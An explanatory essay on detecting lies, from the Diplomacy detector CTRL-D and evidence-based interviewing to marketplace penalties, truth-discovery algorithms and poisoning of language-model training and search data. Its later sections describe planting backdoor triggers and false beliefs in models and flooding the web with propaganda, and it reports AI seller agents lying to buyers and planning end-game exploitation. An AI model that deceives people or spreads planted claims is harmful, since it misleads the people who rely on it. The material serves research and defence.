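Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete to capture 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. Promises aren't binding, so a player can persuade a neighbour to move an army away and take the territory it leaves.

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL-D, a lie detector for Diplomacy. It uses the *value function* of Cicero, Meta's AI for playing the game. This function estimates how well each player will do in the rest of the game after a given set of orders.

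CTRL-D first translates a message into the orders that the sender requests and the orders that the sender promises. Call the recipient *i* and the sender *j*. The requested orders are *â*ᵢ and the promised ones *â*ⱼ. The recipient's own plan is *a*ᵢ, and *a*ⱼ is what the sender might do instead of keeping the promise. The value to each player, *u*, depends on what both of them do. CTRL-D then calculates three differences:

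bait = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ)

switch = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

edge = *u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

Bait is what the recipient expects to gain by going along with the proposal, if the sender keeps the promise. Switch is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks it. Edge is what a sender who breaks the promise gains from the recipient's cooperation.

In one game, Austria offered another player support for an attack on Kiel in exchange for help to take Bulgaria, and then didn't give the support. With made-up values on a scale from 0 (certain defeat) to 100 (certain victory), the calculation might look like this:

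| The recipient | Austria | Value to the recipient | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does as asked | Keeps the promise | 30 | not used |
| Follows own plan | Keeps the promise | 24 | not used |
| Does as asked | Breaks the promise | 15 | 28 |
| Follows own plan | Breaks the promise | not used | 20 |

The bait is 30 − 24 = 6, so the offer is attractive. The switch is 30 − 15 = 15, so the offer would hurt the recipient if it were false. The edge is 28 − 20 = 8, so Austria would gain if the recipient believed it.

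High values do not prove that the sender is lying, because a good alliance also has some bait and any deal that requires trust has some switch. CTRL-D therefore uses a classifier that combines the three values with a BERT representation of the message to judge whether it is deceptive. None of the three values compares what Austria would gain by breaking its promise with what it would gain by keeping it, although that seems the most direct measure of temptation.

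#### Nineteen lies and one false alarm

The training and test messages came from 12 games in which players marked which of their own messages contained lies. These labels are better than most because the players chose when to lie and lied to win. They marked 842 of 17,289 messages, or about 5%.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. For comparison, they asked a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether the sender of each message was being deceptive, and gave it the message, the state of the board, and the orders that Cicero expected the sender to issue.

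| | Lies caught, of 80 | Truthful messages flagged, of 920 | Precision | Recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 19 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.238 | 94% |
| Language model | about 43 | 412 | 0.095 | 0.551 | 55% |
| Believing everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 92% |

CTRL-D missed three-quarters of the lies. But unlike the 74% detector, it was right slightly more often than someone who believes every message, because it hardly ever accused an honest player.

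The language model's accusations were little better than random ones, which would have been correct 8% of the time. It tended to treat any mismatch between a promise and Cicero's expected orders as a lie, although a Diplomacy player often has several reasonable moves. It is also a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform with the same information.

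CTRL-D's precision of 0.950 is based on only 20 flagged messages, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.99. In a second test, the researchers used messages from a collection of 40,000 games played by people and Cicero. Reviewers compared the promise in each flagged message with the orders the sender later gave, and precision fell to 0.727. Even some of the broken promises may not have been lies, since a player can make a promise sincerely and then change their mind. Nobody had labelled the lies in this collection, so the test couldn't measure recall.

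The published comparison also lacks a text-only version of the classifier, so it is unclear how much of CTRL-D's success comes from bait, switch and edge, and how much from the wording.

#### Lies without a proposal

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no explicit move. Players also lied by making excuses, declaring friendship or claiming not to have decided yet, and the value function cannot assess messages like these. When the researchers manually corrected the program's reading of the moves proposed in the other 20, it caught five more.

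Players who knew about the detector could avoid it by staying vague. Rewording a specific offer should help them less, because bait, switch and edge depend on the moves, not on how the sender describes them. To reduce the switch or the edge, a liar would have to propose something that harms the victim less or benefits the liar less. This looks like an advantage over cues such as sensory detail, but Wongkamjan and colleagues did not test CTRL-D in live games against people who could adapt to it.

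Checking claims against incentives requires a model of the speaker's interests. Cicero has one because Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner. A refund desk has no such model, and one might not help much, because honest and dishonest customers gain the same amount from a refund.

The approach suits offers and promises better. Suppose an unknown supplier offers a shop blank mugs at half the usual price if it pays in full in advance. The bait is the saving, and the switch and a dishonest supplier's edge are both the full payment. The shop can remove most of the switch and the edge by insisting on paying after delivery, without having to decide whether the supplier is lying.

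### Asking before showing the evidence

A refund desk is more likely to have records than to have a model of its customers' interests. Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken, and the shop has the courier's photograph of an undamaged box on the doorstep. If the shop sends the photograph with its first reply, a liar can say that the mug must have broken inside the box. If it first asks about the box's condition, a liar has to commit to an answer without knowing what the shop can check, and may well describe a crushed box.

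Psychologists call this approach the *strategic use of evidence*. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reviews the main ways to detect lies from what people say and rates this approach as by far the most promising one that people can carry out themselves. In two meta-analyses it cites, the approach had effects of 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically vary). Counting checkable details had an effect of 0.49 standard deviations.

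They have little hope for methods that are right 70% or even 80% of the time, because a police officer with one suspect can't do much with a verdict that is so often wrong. A contradiction between a statement and a photograph is more useful, since anyone can examine it.

Interviewers can also reveal the evidence in steps, from vague to precise and from a weak source to a strong one. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection*, the interviewer first mentions information that the suspect recently visited the central station. Finally, the interviewer reveals CCTV footage of the suspect collecting a package from a deposit box there, with the date and time. A liar who keeps denying the visit contradicts the footage, and one who gradually admits it contradicts the earlier denials. An honest traveller would probably have mentioned the package at the start.

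Honest people also sometimes contradict the evidence, because they forget or misremember. Brennen and Magnussen therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt. The evidence can also be wrong, as when a courier's photograph of the wrong doorstep makes an honest customer look like a liar. The damage can be worse in police interviews. Research summarised in *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* links fabricated evidence to false confessions.

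#### Asking for something to check

A shop without records can ask the customer for details it could verify, which liars tend to avoid giving. *Applying the Verifiability Approach to insurance claims settings* (2017) reports that accuracy rose from around chance to around 80% when interviewers told claimants they would check their statements for such details. An honest claimant who hears this can add a witness's name or the place where they bought the item, while a liar has few details they can safely add.

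Brennen and Magnussen are cautious about this method because most of the studies were too small, its inventors co-wrote many of the studies that found the largest effects, and nobody had shown that it worked in the field.

If the shop counts the details but never checks them, liars can invent some. The warning will keep working only if the shop checks often enough for liars to take it seriously.

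Good questions can also make a guilty person more willing to confess. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which four of 33 students had cheated. The questioner threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the study, but said it wouldn't be so bad if they had done it for money. All four cheaters confessed, and no innocent student did. Other students who watched the tapes were right 92.7% of the time, only modestly better than the 88% they would have scored by believing all 33. But the confessions identified the cheaters without anyone having to read faces.

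### Can a machine ask the questions?

A language model could conduct interviews like these cheaply enough for a refund desk to use, but no published study appears to have tested an AI interviewer that holds back evidence while questioning people who may be lying. Recent studies have tested parts of the task.

Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects*, reversed the roles by having AI play suspects for people to practise on. They gave 78 interviewers either instruction in the strategic use of evidence, instruction plus practice with the AI suspects, or neither. Each interviewer then questioned a person who was either lying or telling the truth. Those who had practised judged more accurately than those with no training, but their advantage over those who had only instruction was not robust.

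#### An AI interviewer and 63 real people

*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI interviewer to test *personas*, chatbots that play a person with a particular age, job and family. The method borrows from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. One model asks ten basic questions and then 40 follow-ups, each building on earlier answers. Another model picks out places, organisations and other details that the interviewer can look up online. If the interviewee claims to teach a certain university course, the interviewer searches for the course and asks whether it is the right one. It then repeats the basic questions to see whether the answers have changed.

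The researchers interviewed 63 real people and 80 personas from eight sources. The people were more consistent overall than any of the eight groups of personas. However, the evaluating model judged that about 6% of the people's answers, or about three per interview, contradicted something they had said earlier. Five of the eight groups of personas had fewer contradictions, but they did worse overall mainly because they evaded questions, gave irrelevant answers or offered fewer facts that the interviewer could check.

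The people took part as themselves, so the study doesn't show how well the method would catch a human liar. It does suggest that the method could flag many honest people. If 6% of honest answers contradict an earlier one, and the contradictions are independent, about 95% of honest people will contradict themselves at least once in 50 answers. A refund desk that rejected everyone who contradicted themselves would then reject nearly all of its honest customers. Some of the contradictions may also be the evaluator's mistakes. It marked replies like "I already answered that" as inconsistent when people were asked a repeated question.

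#### Checking a caller's story against records

*Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) tests whether language models can compare an account with records. It simulates the daily lives of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and the phone, bank and number-plate records those lives would generate. Sixteen recent models had 20 minutes per task to search the records.

In three of the 32 tasks, the model received a false emergency call without being told it was false. In one, a man reported that an armed intruder was forcing his way into a house. The records showed that the caller's phone was nowhere near the house and that nobody else's phone had gone there. He had also called the occupant twice and been rejected. The model had to work out that the caller was behind the incident.

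Five of the models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol, got full marks on all three tasks, though two of the five had taken a version of one task that the researchers later corrected. A bigger weakness of the test is that none of the callers was honest, and the caller was the culprit in at least two of the three cases. A model that always blamed the caller would have done well, and the tasks couldn't measure how often models would accuse honest callers.

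Results elsewhere in the benchmark suggest that false accusations are a serious risk. When the researchers asked who had abducted someone a few minutes earlier, 12 of the 16 models named the wrong people and the other four declined to answer. The researchers deducted points for a wrong name and gave zero for declining, because the records don't always contain enough evidence to identify anyone.

A shop usually has only its own order history, the courier's tracking data and whatever the customer agrees to send. It has no right to its customers' phone locations or bank records, and most people would not want it to have that right.

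### Penalties when nobody knows the truth

A marketplace has no records to check some claims against. It may never learn whether a seller's T-shirts are organic cotton, but it does receive complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty called CARP that uses only those complaints and the seller's current rating. Every seller in their experiments was an AI agent, so the results don't show how human sellers would behave.

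Each agent saw some of a product's true features and wrote a listing to compete with its rivals. Telling the agents to be honest did not work. Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of the features they added were false.

The difficulty for the marketplace is that satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. If the marketplace punished every complaint, it would hurt honest sellers as well. CARP therefore ignores complaints up to a threshold:

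penalty = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

*D* is the seller's complaint rate, *τ* is the threshold, and *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, which the marketplace shows as a rating out of five stars. The constant *c* sets the overall severity, and *λ* makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. In the experiments, *τ* was about 7.5% and *λ* about 3.6.

An honest seller with a 5% complaint rate loses no reputation. A seller with a 20% complaint rate is 12.5 percentage points over the threshold. If *c* is 1, a five-star seller with that rate loses 4.6 × 0.125 = 0.575 of its reputation, or nearly three stars. A two-star seller with the same rate would lose about a star and a half. The penalty is larger for trusted sellers because buyers question them less, so each lie produces fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues assumed the size of this effect and did not measure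 it.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP. They lost 9% of their sales under a penalty proportional to complaints, and 11% under CARP without the threshold. CARP also had the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers of the policies compared.

The penalty alone barely changed how much the agents lied. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of sellers with low ratings. The agents became more honest only when the researchers followed a drop in an agent's rating with a note to reconsider what might have hurt its reputation and sales. When the agents also kept the note in memory, the share of false features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A human seller would probably notice falling sales without a note, but might respond by opening a new account.

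#### Staying just under the threshold

A careful liar can avoid a penalty by keeping complaints just below the level that triggers it. Suppose 60% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied buyers complain. A seller can then mislead 4.5% of buyers and keep the complaint rate at 7.5%. If only 10% of misled buyers complain, the seller can mislead half of all buyers at the same complaint rate and still avoid the penalty.

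CARP therefore depends on buyers finding out whether a claim was true, though the marketplace itself doesn't need to know. Buyers will soon notice that a "waterproof" jacket leaks, but they may never discover that "organic" cotton isn't organic. The scheme offers little protection against lies that buyers are unlikely to discover.

CARP also treats mistaken complaints as accidents that happen at a steady rate. A rival with a few dozen accounts, or customers who fake photographs of dead crabs, could post enough false complaints to push an honest seller over the threshold.

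### Putting money behind a claim

A good reputation matters less to a seller who is about to leave the market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left. In the paper's simulation, the language model GPT-4o played both the sellers and the buyers. When ratings were the only check on the sellers' honesty, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game.

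The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, called a *warrant*. A buyer who suspects a lie can pay $1 for a check and receives the deposit if the claim was false. An honest sale of a high-quality product earns the seller $4. Selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one earns $6, but the seller loses an $8 deposit if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. If buyers challenge a share *q* of such sales, the average profit from the lie is

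6 − 8*q*

This is less than $4 when *q* is above one in four. Buyers therefore don't have to check every purchase. They have a reason to check suspicious ones because a successful challenge earns them $7 after the fee.

Sales of misrepresented products fell from about 46 per run to 14 when warrants were available, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Both sellers and buyers did better on average. When messages about a price war put sellers under pressure, the benefit was weaker, and deception was about as common as with ratings alone. These figures are averages of only five runs with one model. Lei and colleagues also cite an experiment with AI sellers and human buyers in which warrants reduced cheating.

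Warrants work even if the seller never trades again, but they require someone who can inspect the product and settle any dispute. They also work only if sellers use them. Buyers can take a missing warrant as a bad sign, as with the certificates for used phones.

### What a customer's history can show

When a customer claims a refund, the shop needs the customer's history rather than the seller's. Suppose 2% of parcels arrive damaged, and a shop investigates anyone who has reported damage on at least four of their last ten orders. An honest customer would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching that threshold, compared with 62% for someone who falsely reports damage on 40% of orders.

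If 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 customers lie at that rate, the rule flags 618 liars and about three honest people, a precision above 99%. This isn't directly comparable with the text detector's 13%, which is for single messages rather than customers, but it shows that a shop can learn a lot from repeated dealings without reading the complaints.

The calculation assumes that damage is random among honest customers, but some of them will have a careless courier. If one honest customer in a hundred has a fifth of their parcels arrive damaged, the rule flags about 123 honest people instead of three, and precision falls to 83%. The shop could correct for this by comparing each customer with others on the same delivery route.

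The shop may already have paid for four mugs by the time the rule flags a liar. The rule also cannot flag someone who opens a new account for every order. For a customer with no history, the shop has to rely on the courier's records or ask for the mug back.

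## What happens when the lies are in the data an AI learns from or looks up?

A courier's records help a refund desk because customers can't write in them. Language models depend heavily on web pages, which almost anyone can write. A false page can affect a model's answers if the developer included it in the training data or if the model finds it through a web search while answering a question.

The damage is easier to undo when the page came from a search, because the company can block the site. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), argues that training data has no such remedy. Once a falsehood has shaped the model's weights, the developer would have to retrain the model at great expense. But a page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, whereas a page in the training data affects nobody until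 the developer releases a new model.

### What next-word training rewards

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. It gives each possible word a probability, and the training program calculates a penalty from the probability *p* of the word that actually came next:

penalty = −log *p*

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty. Suppose 900 web pages say that lightning started a certain bushfire and 100 say that an arsonist did. The penalty is smallest if the model gives "lightning" a probability of 90% and "arsonist" 10%. If a propagandist posts 800 more pages about the arsonist, the prediction that minimizes the penalty becomes 50% for each, regardless of what actually started the fire.

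The rest of the page can still provide a hint, because false claims tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the events were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

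A model can therefore predict the rest of a page better if it tracks whether the page has been accurate so far. To test whether models learn to do this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one on artificial data. Each training example gave an attribute for each of two subjects (France's capital and Churchill's nationality, say), and the attributes were either both correct or both random. The model first memorised the correct attributes. Later, its internal representations of true and false examples separated, and it predicted the second attribute more confidently when the first was correct.

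If a share *ρ* of the examples is true, this ability reduces the average penalty on the second attribute by up to

−*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂ (1 − *ρ*)

That is 1 bit when half the examples are false but only 0.14 bits when 2% are, so training on mostly honest text puts less pressure on a model to develop it. "True" here means whichever attribute appears most often with a subject in the training data, so a falsehood that people repeat often enough would count as true.

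Models can also learn which sources to learn from. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model on statements about which alias belonged to whom. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one for statements that agreed with the rest of the training data and one for statements that contradicted it. When the researchers then trained the model on new statements, it absorbed more from those with the reliable tag, although nothing in the new data showed which statements were right.

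The effect was small, but it grew with model size. In one test, the model learned even more from statements with a tag it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain. A model that learns to rely on a tag can also be misled when a liar uses it. For example, a lie published on a site with a good record may benefit from that record.

### Planting a malfunction and planting a belief

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on data poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and planted documents in the training data meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents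 were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

This result concerns a different task from the theoretical limit of a few per cent for malicious examples, so the two aren't directly comparable, even though this one looks much worse. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the data, so no honest text counteracted the malicious examples, whereas a false claim about bushfires has to compete with all the true ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a model repeat a lie. Anthropic limits the finding to simple, low-stakes malfunctions. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a similar malfunction that the researchers had planted in another model.

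Other researchers have planted false beliefs in models, which took far more material. ("Belief" here means only that the model uses a claim consistently, even when challenged.) In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 documents for each false claim and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models generally applied their false claims to indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and maintained them through four rounds of argument with another model.

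Blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) found that when models received repeated false statements during further training, probability moved from the correct answers to the incorrect ones, while the models' overall uncertainty stayed about the same. A company therefore can't rely on hesitant answers to detect poisoned data.

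#### Wrong answers and wrong decisions

A model that gives a false answer may not act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In a guessing game, the model then answered questions about whether a country's capital was among four given cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to choose one of eight cities.

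The rule chose the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time, depending on the model. But it also chose other wrong cities more often, because some of the model's answers were consistent with Paris and others with Berlin. Correct choices fell by 3 to 26 percentage points compared with the same models trained on true statements. An auditor who only asked for the capital of France would overestimate how often the rule chooses the planted answer and miss the other errors.

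Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had reported taking legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arsonists arrested. After a Qwen3.5 model was trained on 100 passages based on such posts, 15 of its 36 accounts of the fires included arrests for arson, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 false accounts were replies to prompts that didn't mention arson.

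### From the open web to the training data

All these experimenters chose the training data themselves. A propagandist has to get pages past a web crawler and then past the developer's filters.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood language models' training data rather than to attract human readers. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of its billions of pages.

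It is harder to show that a model has learned from these articles. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of known articles to see whether it would reproduce the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't cover them. But the model completed, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab did not test whether the model would repeat the article's claims to someone who asked about Ukraine.

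Other campaigns had less success. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the ones DFRLab tried. Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, used JavaScript to load the text on its pages, which the crawler doesn't run, so it archived empty pages. But Glassbridge's sites also carried press releases that the crawler could read, and the model reproduced one almost word for word, an advertisement for an Iraq War documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

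Developers can also block known propaganda sites before training, as TildeOpen's developers did. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, which catches propaganda from unfamiliar sites but can remove honest writing. Blocking sites helps less when the lies appear on reputable ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that outsiders could get text into training data through public discussion sections on other people's websites. They argue that assessing the danger requires measuring how much of this text survives crawling and filtering.

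### Hot dogs and an eye disease

A deceiver who relies on an AI's web search can skip most of these obstacles. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published an article on his own website about the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had heard manipulating chatbots could be as easy as writing a blog post. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated his claims, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

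The trick worked because a chatbot searches the web for what its training data doesn't cover, as Futurism notes. Almost nobody writes about journalists who eat hot dogs, so Germain had no competition. A person searching for the topic would have found the same article, but also seen that it was on the winner's own website.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly affected the eyes of people who used screens too much. She and her team planted two fake papers about it, with an author from a made-up university in a made-up city. The name was also a clue that the disease was fake, since "mania" is a psychiatric term. According to Smithsonian Magazine, someone who described sore eyes and pink eyelids to ChatGPT might have read in its reply that bixonimania was the cause.

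Oddity Central's *Bixonimania* reports that people fell for the fake papers too, and that other researchers cited them in peer-reviewed articles. This may be the closest available comparison between people and chatbots, because no published experiment seems to have given both the same planted pages. The comparison is imperfect, since those researchers may have got the references from a chatbot and never read the papers. Any who did read them could have noticed the fake university.

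### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

Auditors disagree widely about how often this happens, largely because they ask different questions. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a rate of 5% in a test the following month. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times from Britain and Switzerland, and 21 of the 416 answers supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but 30 of those did not use it to support the claim.

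These researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all its prompts, and counting answers that had labelled the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading questions, and prompts from people who want to spread a lie, by saying that real users behave this way. Both audits deliberately asked about known falsehoods, so neither rate measures how often a chatbot gives false answers in ordinary use.

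Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites were in answers about narrow claims that reputable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers conclude that the cause was probably a *data void*, a topic with little reliable information, rather than a successful campaign to influence chatbots. Riddle Russia reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, also found that data voids were important. But a liar can seek out a data void, as Germain did, so the finding doesn't rule out manipulation.

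NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers a wider range of news. In January 2026 the company tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. It tested the same chatbots again in May, but its public summary doesn't include an overall rate.

The latest audit, from August, covered 10 claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had promoted. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk these claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap was mostly because Chinese chatbots declined to answer. A refusal is unhelpful but doesn't spread the false claim, so the 53% is not comparable with January's 28%.

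NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, since it invites readers of these audits to ask about working with it. The audits are also small. The rates it published for individual chatbots in 2025, such as 10%, 36.67% and 56.67%, are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per chatbot. In a sample that small, a chatbot that repeats 35% of false claims in the long run could score anywhere from about 18% to 52% by chance.

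### Working out which sources to trust

A system that finds conflicting pages could follow the majority, but a liar can publish many pages. *Truth discovery* is a family of algorithms that estimate how reliable each source is and how likely each claim is, using each estimate to improve the other. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Give every source the same weight.
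2. For each question, choose the answer with the strongest weighted support.
3. Give each source a new weight, based on how often it gave the chosen answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Suppose three websites state whether each of ten jackets is waterproof.

| Jackets | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4–6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 | Yes | No | Yes |
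| 10 | No | Yes | Yes |

With equal weights, the majority answer is "yes" for every jacket. Site A gave that answer nine times, and B and C gave it seven times each. A simple way to set the new weights is to treat them as the odds that a source is right:

weight = (answers that match + 1) / (answers that don't match + 1)

The added 1s keep the weight finite for a source with a perfect record. A's weight is 10/2 = 5, while B and C each get 8/4 = 2. If the sites work independently, the support for an answer is the product of the weights of the sites that gave it. For jacket 10, "yes" has 2 × 2 = 4 and "no" has 5, so the algorithm overrules the majority and switches to "no" because A has the better record. All ten of A's answers now match, which raises its weight to 11, and the weights of B and C fall to 1.4. The answers then stop changing.

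#### When two of the sources are one liar

Now suppose that site A is right about ten other jackets, four of which leak, and that the manufacturer secretly runs B and C. B and C tell the truth about the six good jackets but call the four leaky ones waterproof. They always agree, so they always form the majority. Each gets a weight of 11, while A's falls to 1.4. On the leaky jackets, the lie has a support of 121 and the truth has 1.4. Repeating the steps doesn't change this, and A, the only honest site, ends up with the worst rating.

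The result would be the same if the manufacturer didn't own site C and C's owner had copied B's page without checking it. The Pravda network used repetition on a much larger scale. By NewsGuard's count, its 3.6 million articles spread 207 false claims, an average of over 17,000 articles per claim.

Some algorithms check for copying. Independent sources rarely make the same mistakes, so two sites that share many of them have probably copied from each other or from a third. But the algorithm must first identify the mistakes, and here it has classified the shared lies as correct. Even if it detected that B and C were one source, it would be left with two sources that contradict each other on the four leaky jackets.

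Li and colleagues report that even a small set of verified facts can improve the results. Suppose the shop sprays two of the disputed jackets with water and both leak. If the shop sets the weights from these tests alone, A gets a weight of 3/1 = 3, and B and C get 1/3 each. On the other two disputed jackets, A's answer wins by 27 to 1, or by 9 to 1 if the shop counts B and C as a single source.

A careful liar would respond by telling the truth about anything the shop is likely to test. Most truth-discovery methods assume that a source is equally reliable on every question, so a site could build a good record on ordinary jackets and then lie about the one it most wants to sell.

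### Have search and longer reasoning solved the problem?

The audits offer only modest evidence that planted claims are becoming less of a problem, even though newer chatbots can search the web, rank what they find and reason for longer before they answer.

Search has made chatbots more useful but also more exposed to false information. NewsGuard's 2025 audit found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that this rate had doubled in a year. Over the same period, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If they repeated about 17% of the claims in 2024, they must have debunked about 52%, compared with 65% in 2025. They gave more correct answers in 2025, but the false share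 of their answers rose from about a quarter to just over a third.

The rate had improved from 35% to just over 28% by January 2026, but NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims from current news, so the later set may have been easier. The 2026 audits included ChatGPT-5.2, which is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones could do better.

Blocking bad sources helps until the liar publishes somewhere else. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began to cite the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. In the August 2026 audit, Copilot cited an article from AmigoNews.net to support a false claim about a petition against Taiwan's president. NewsGuard describes AmigoNews.net as part of a network of 13 fake news sites.

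Whether longer reasoning helps seems to depend on where the model got the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in Qwen 3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to 30 steps before it answered. The false beliefs persisted, perhaps because the model reasons from the same weights that contain the error.

Models give up a claim more easily if they have only read it in their prompt. When Slocum and colleagues put false claims in the prompt instead of the training data, models often abandoned them if asked to examine them critically. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar result even in models that researchers had specially trained to accept such claims. A chatbot may therefore reject a false web page on reflection if its training data covered the subject accurately.

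A chatbot couldn't work out who won a hot-dog contest in South Dakota by reasoning alone. But it could notice that its only source was the website of the person who claimed to have won, and say so in its answer. Users could then decide how much to believe, as they would if they had found the page themselves.

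## How can an AI beat the best human players and still be fooled?

A chatbot that repeats a made-up hot-dog result may be no better than people at judging websites. Board games give a clearer test, because some programs play them far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

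KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible (International Business Times Australia, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, 2026). Yet a Go expert who knew of a particular weakness had already beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start. KataGo's *worst-case performance*, meaning how well it plays against the opponent most able to exploit it, is therefore far worse than its average performance.

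### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses these estimates to search through possible continuations before it plays. At 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's weights.

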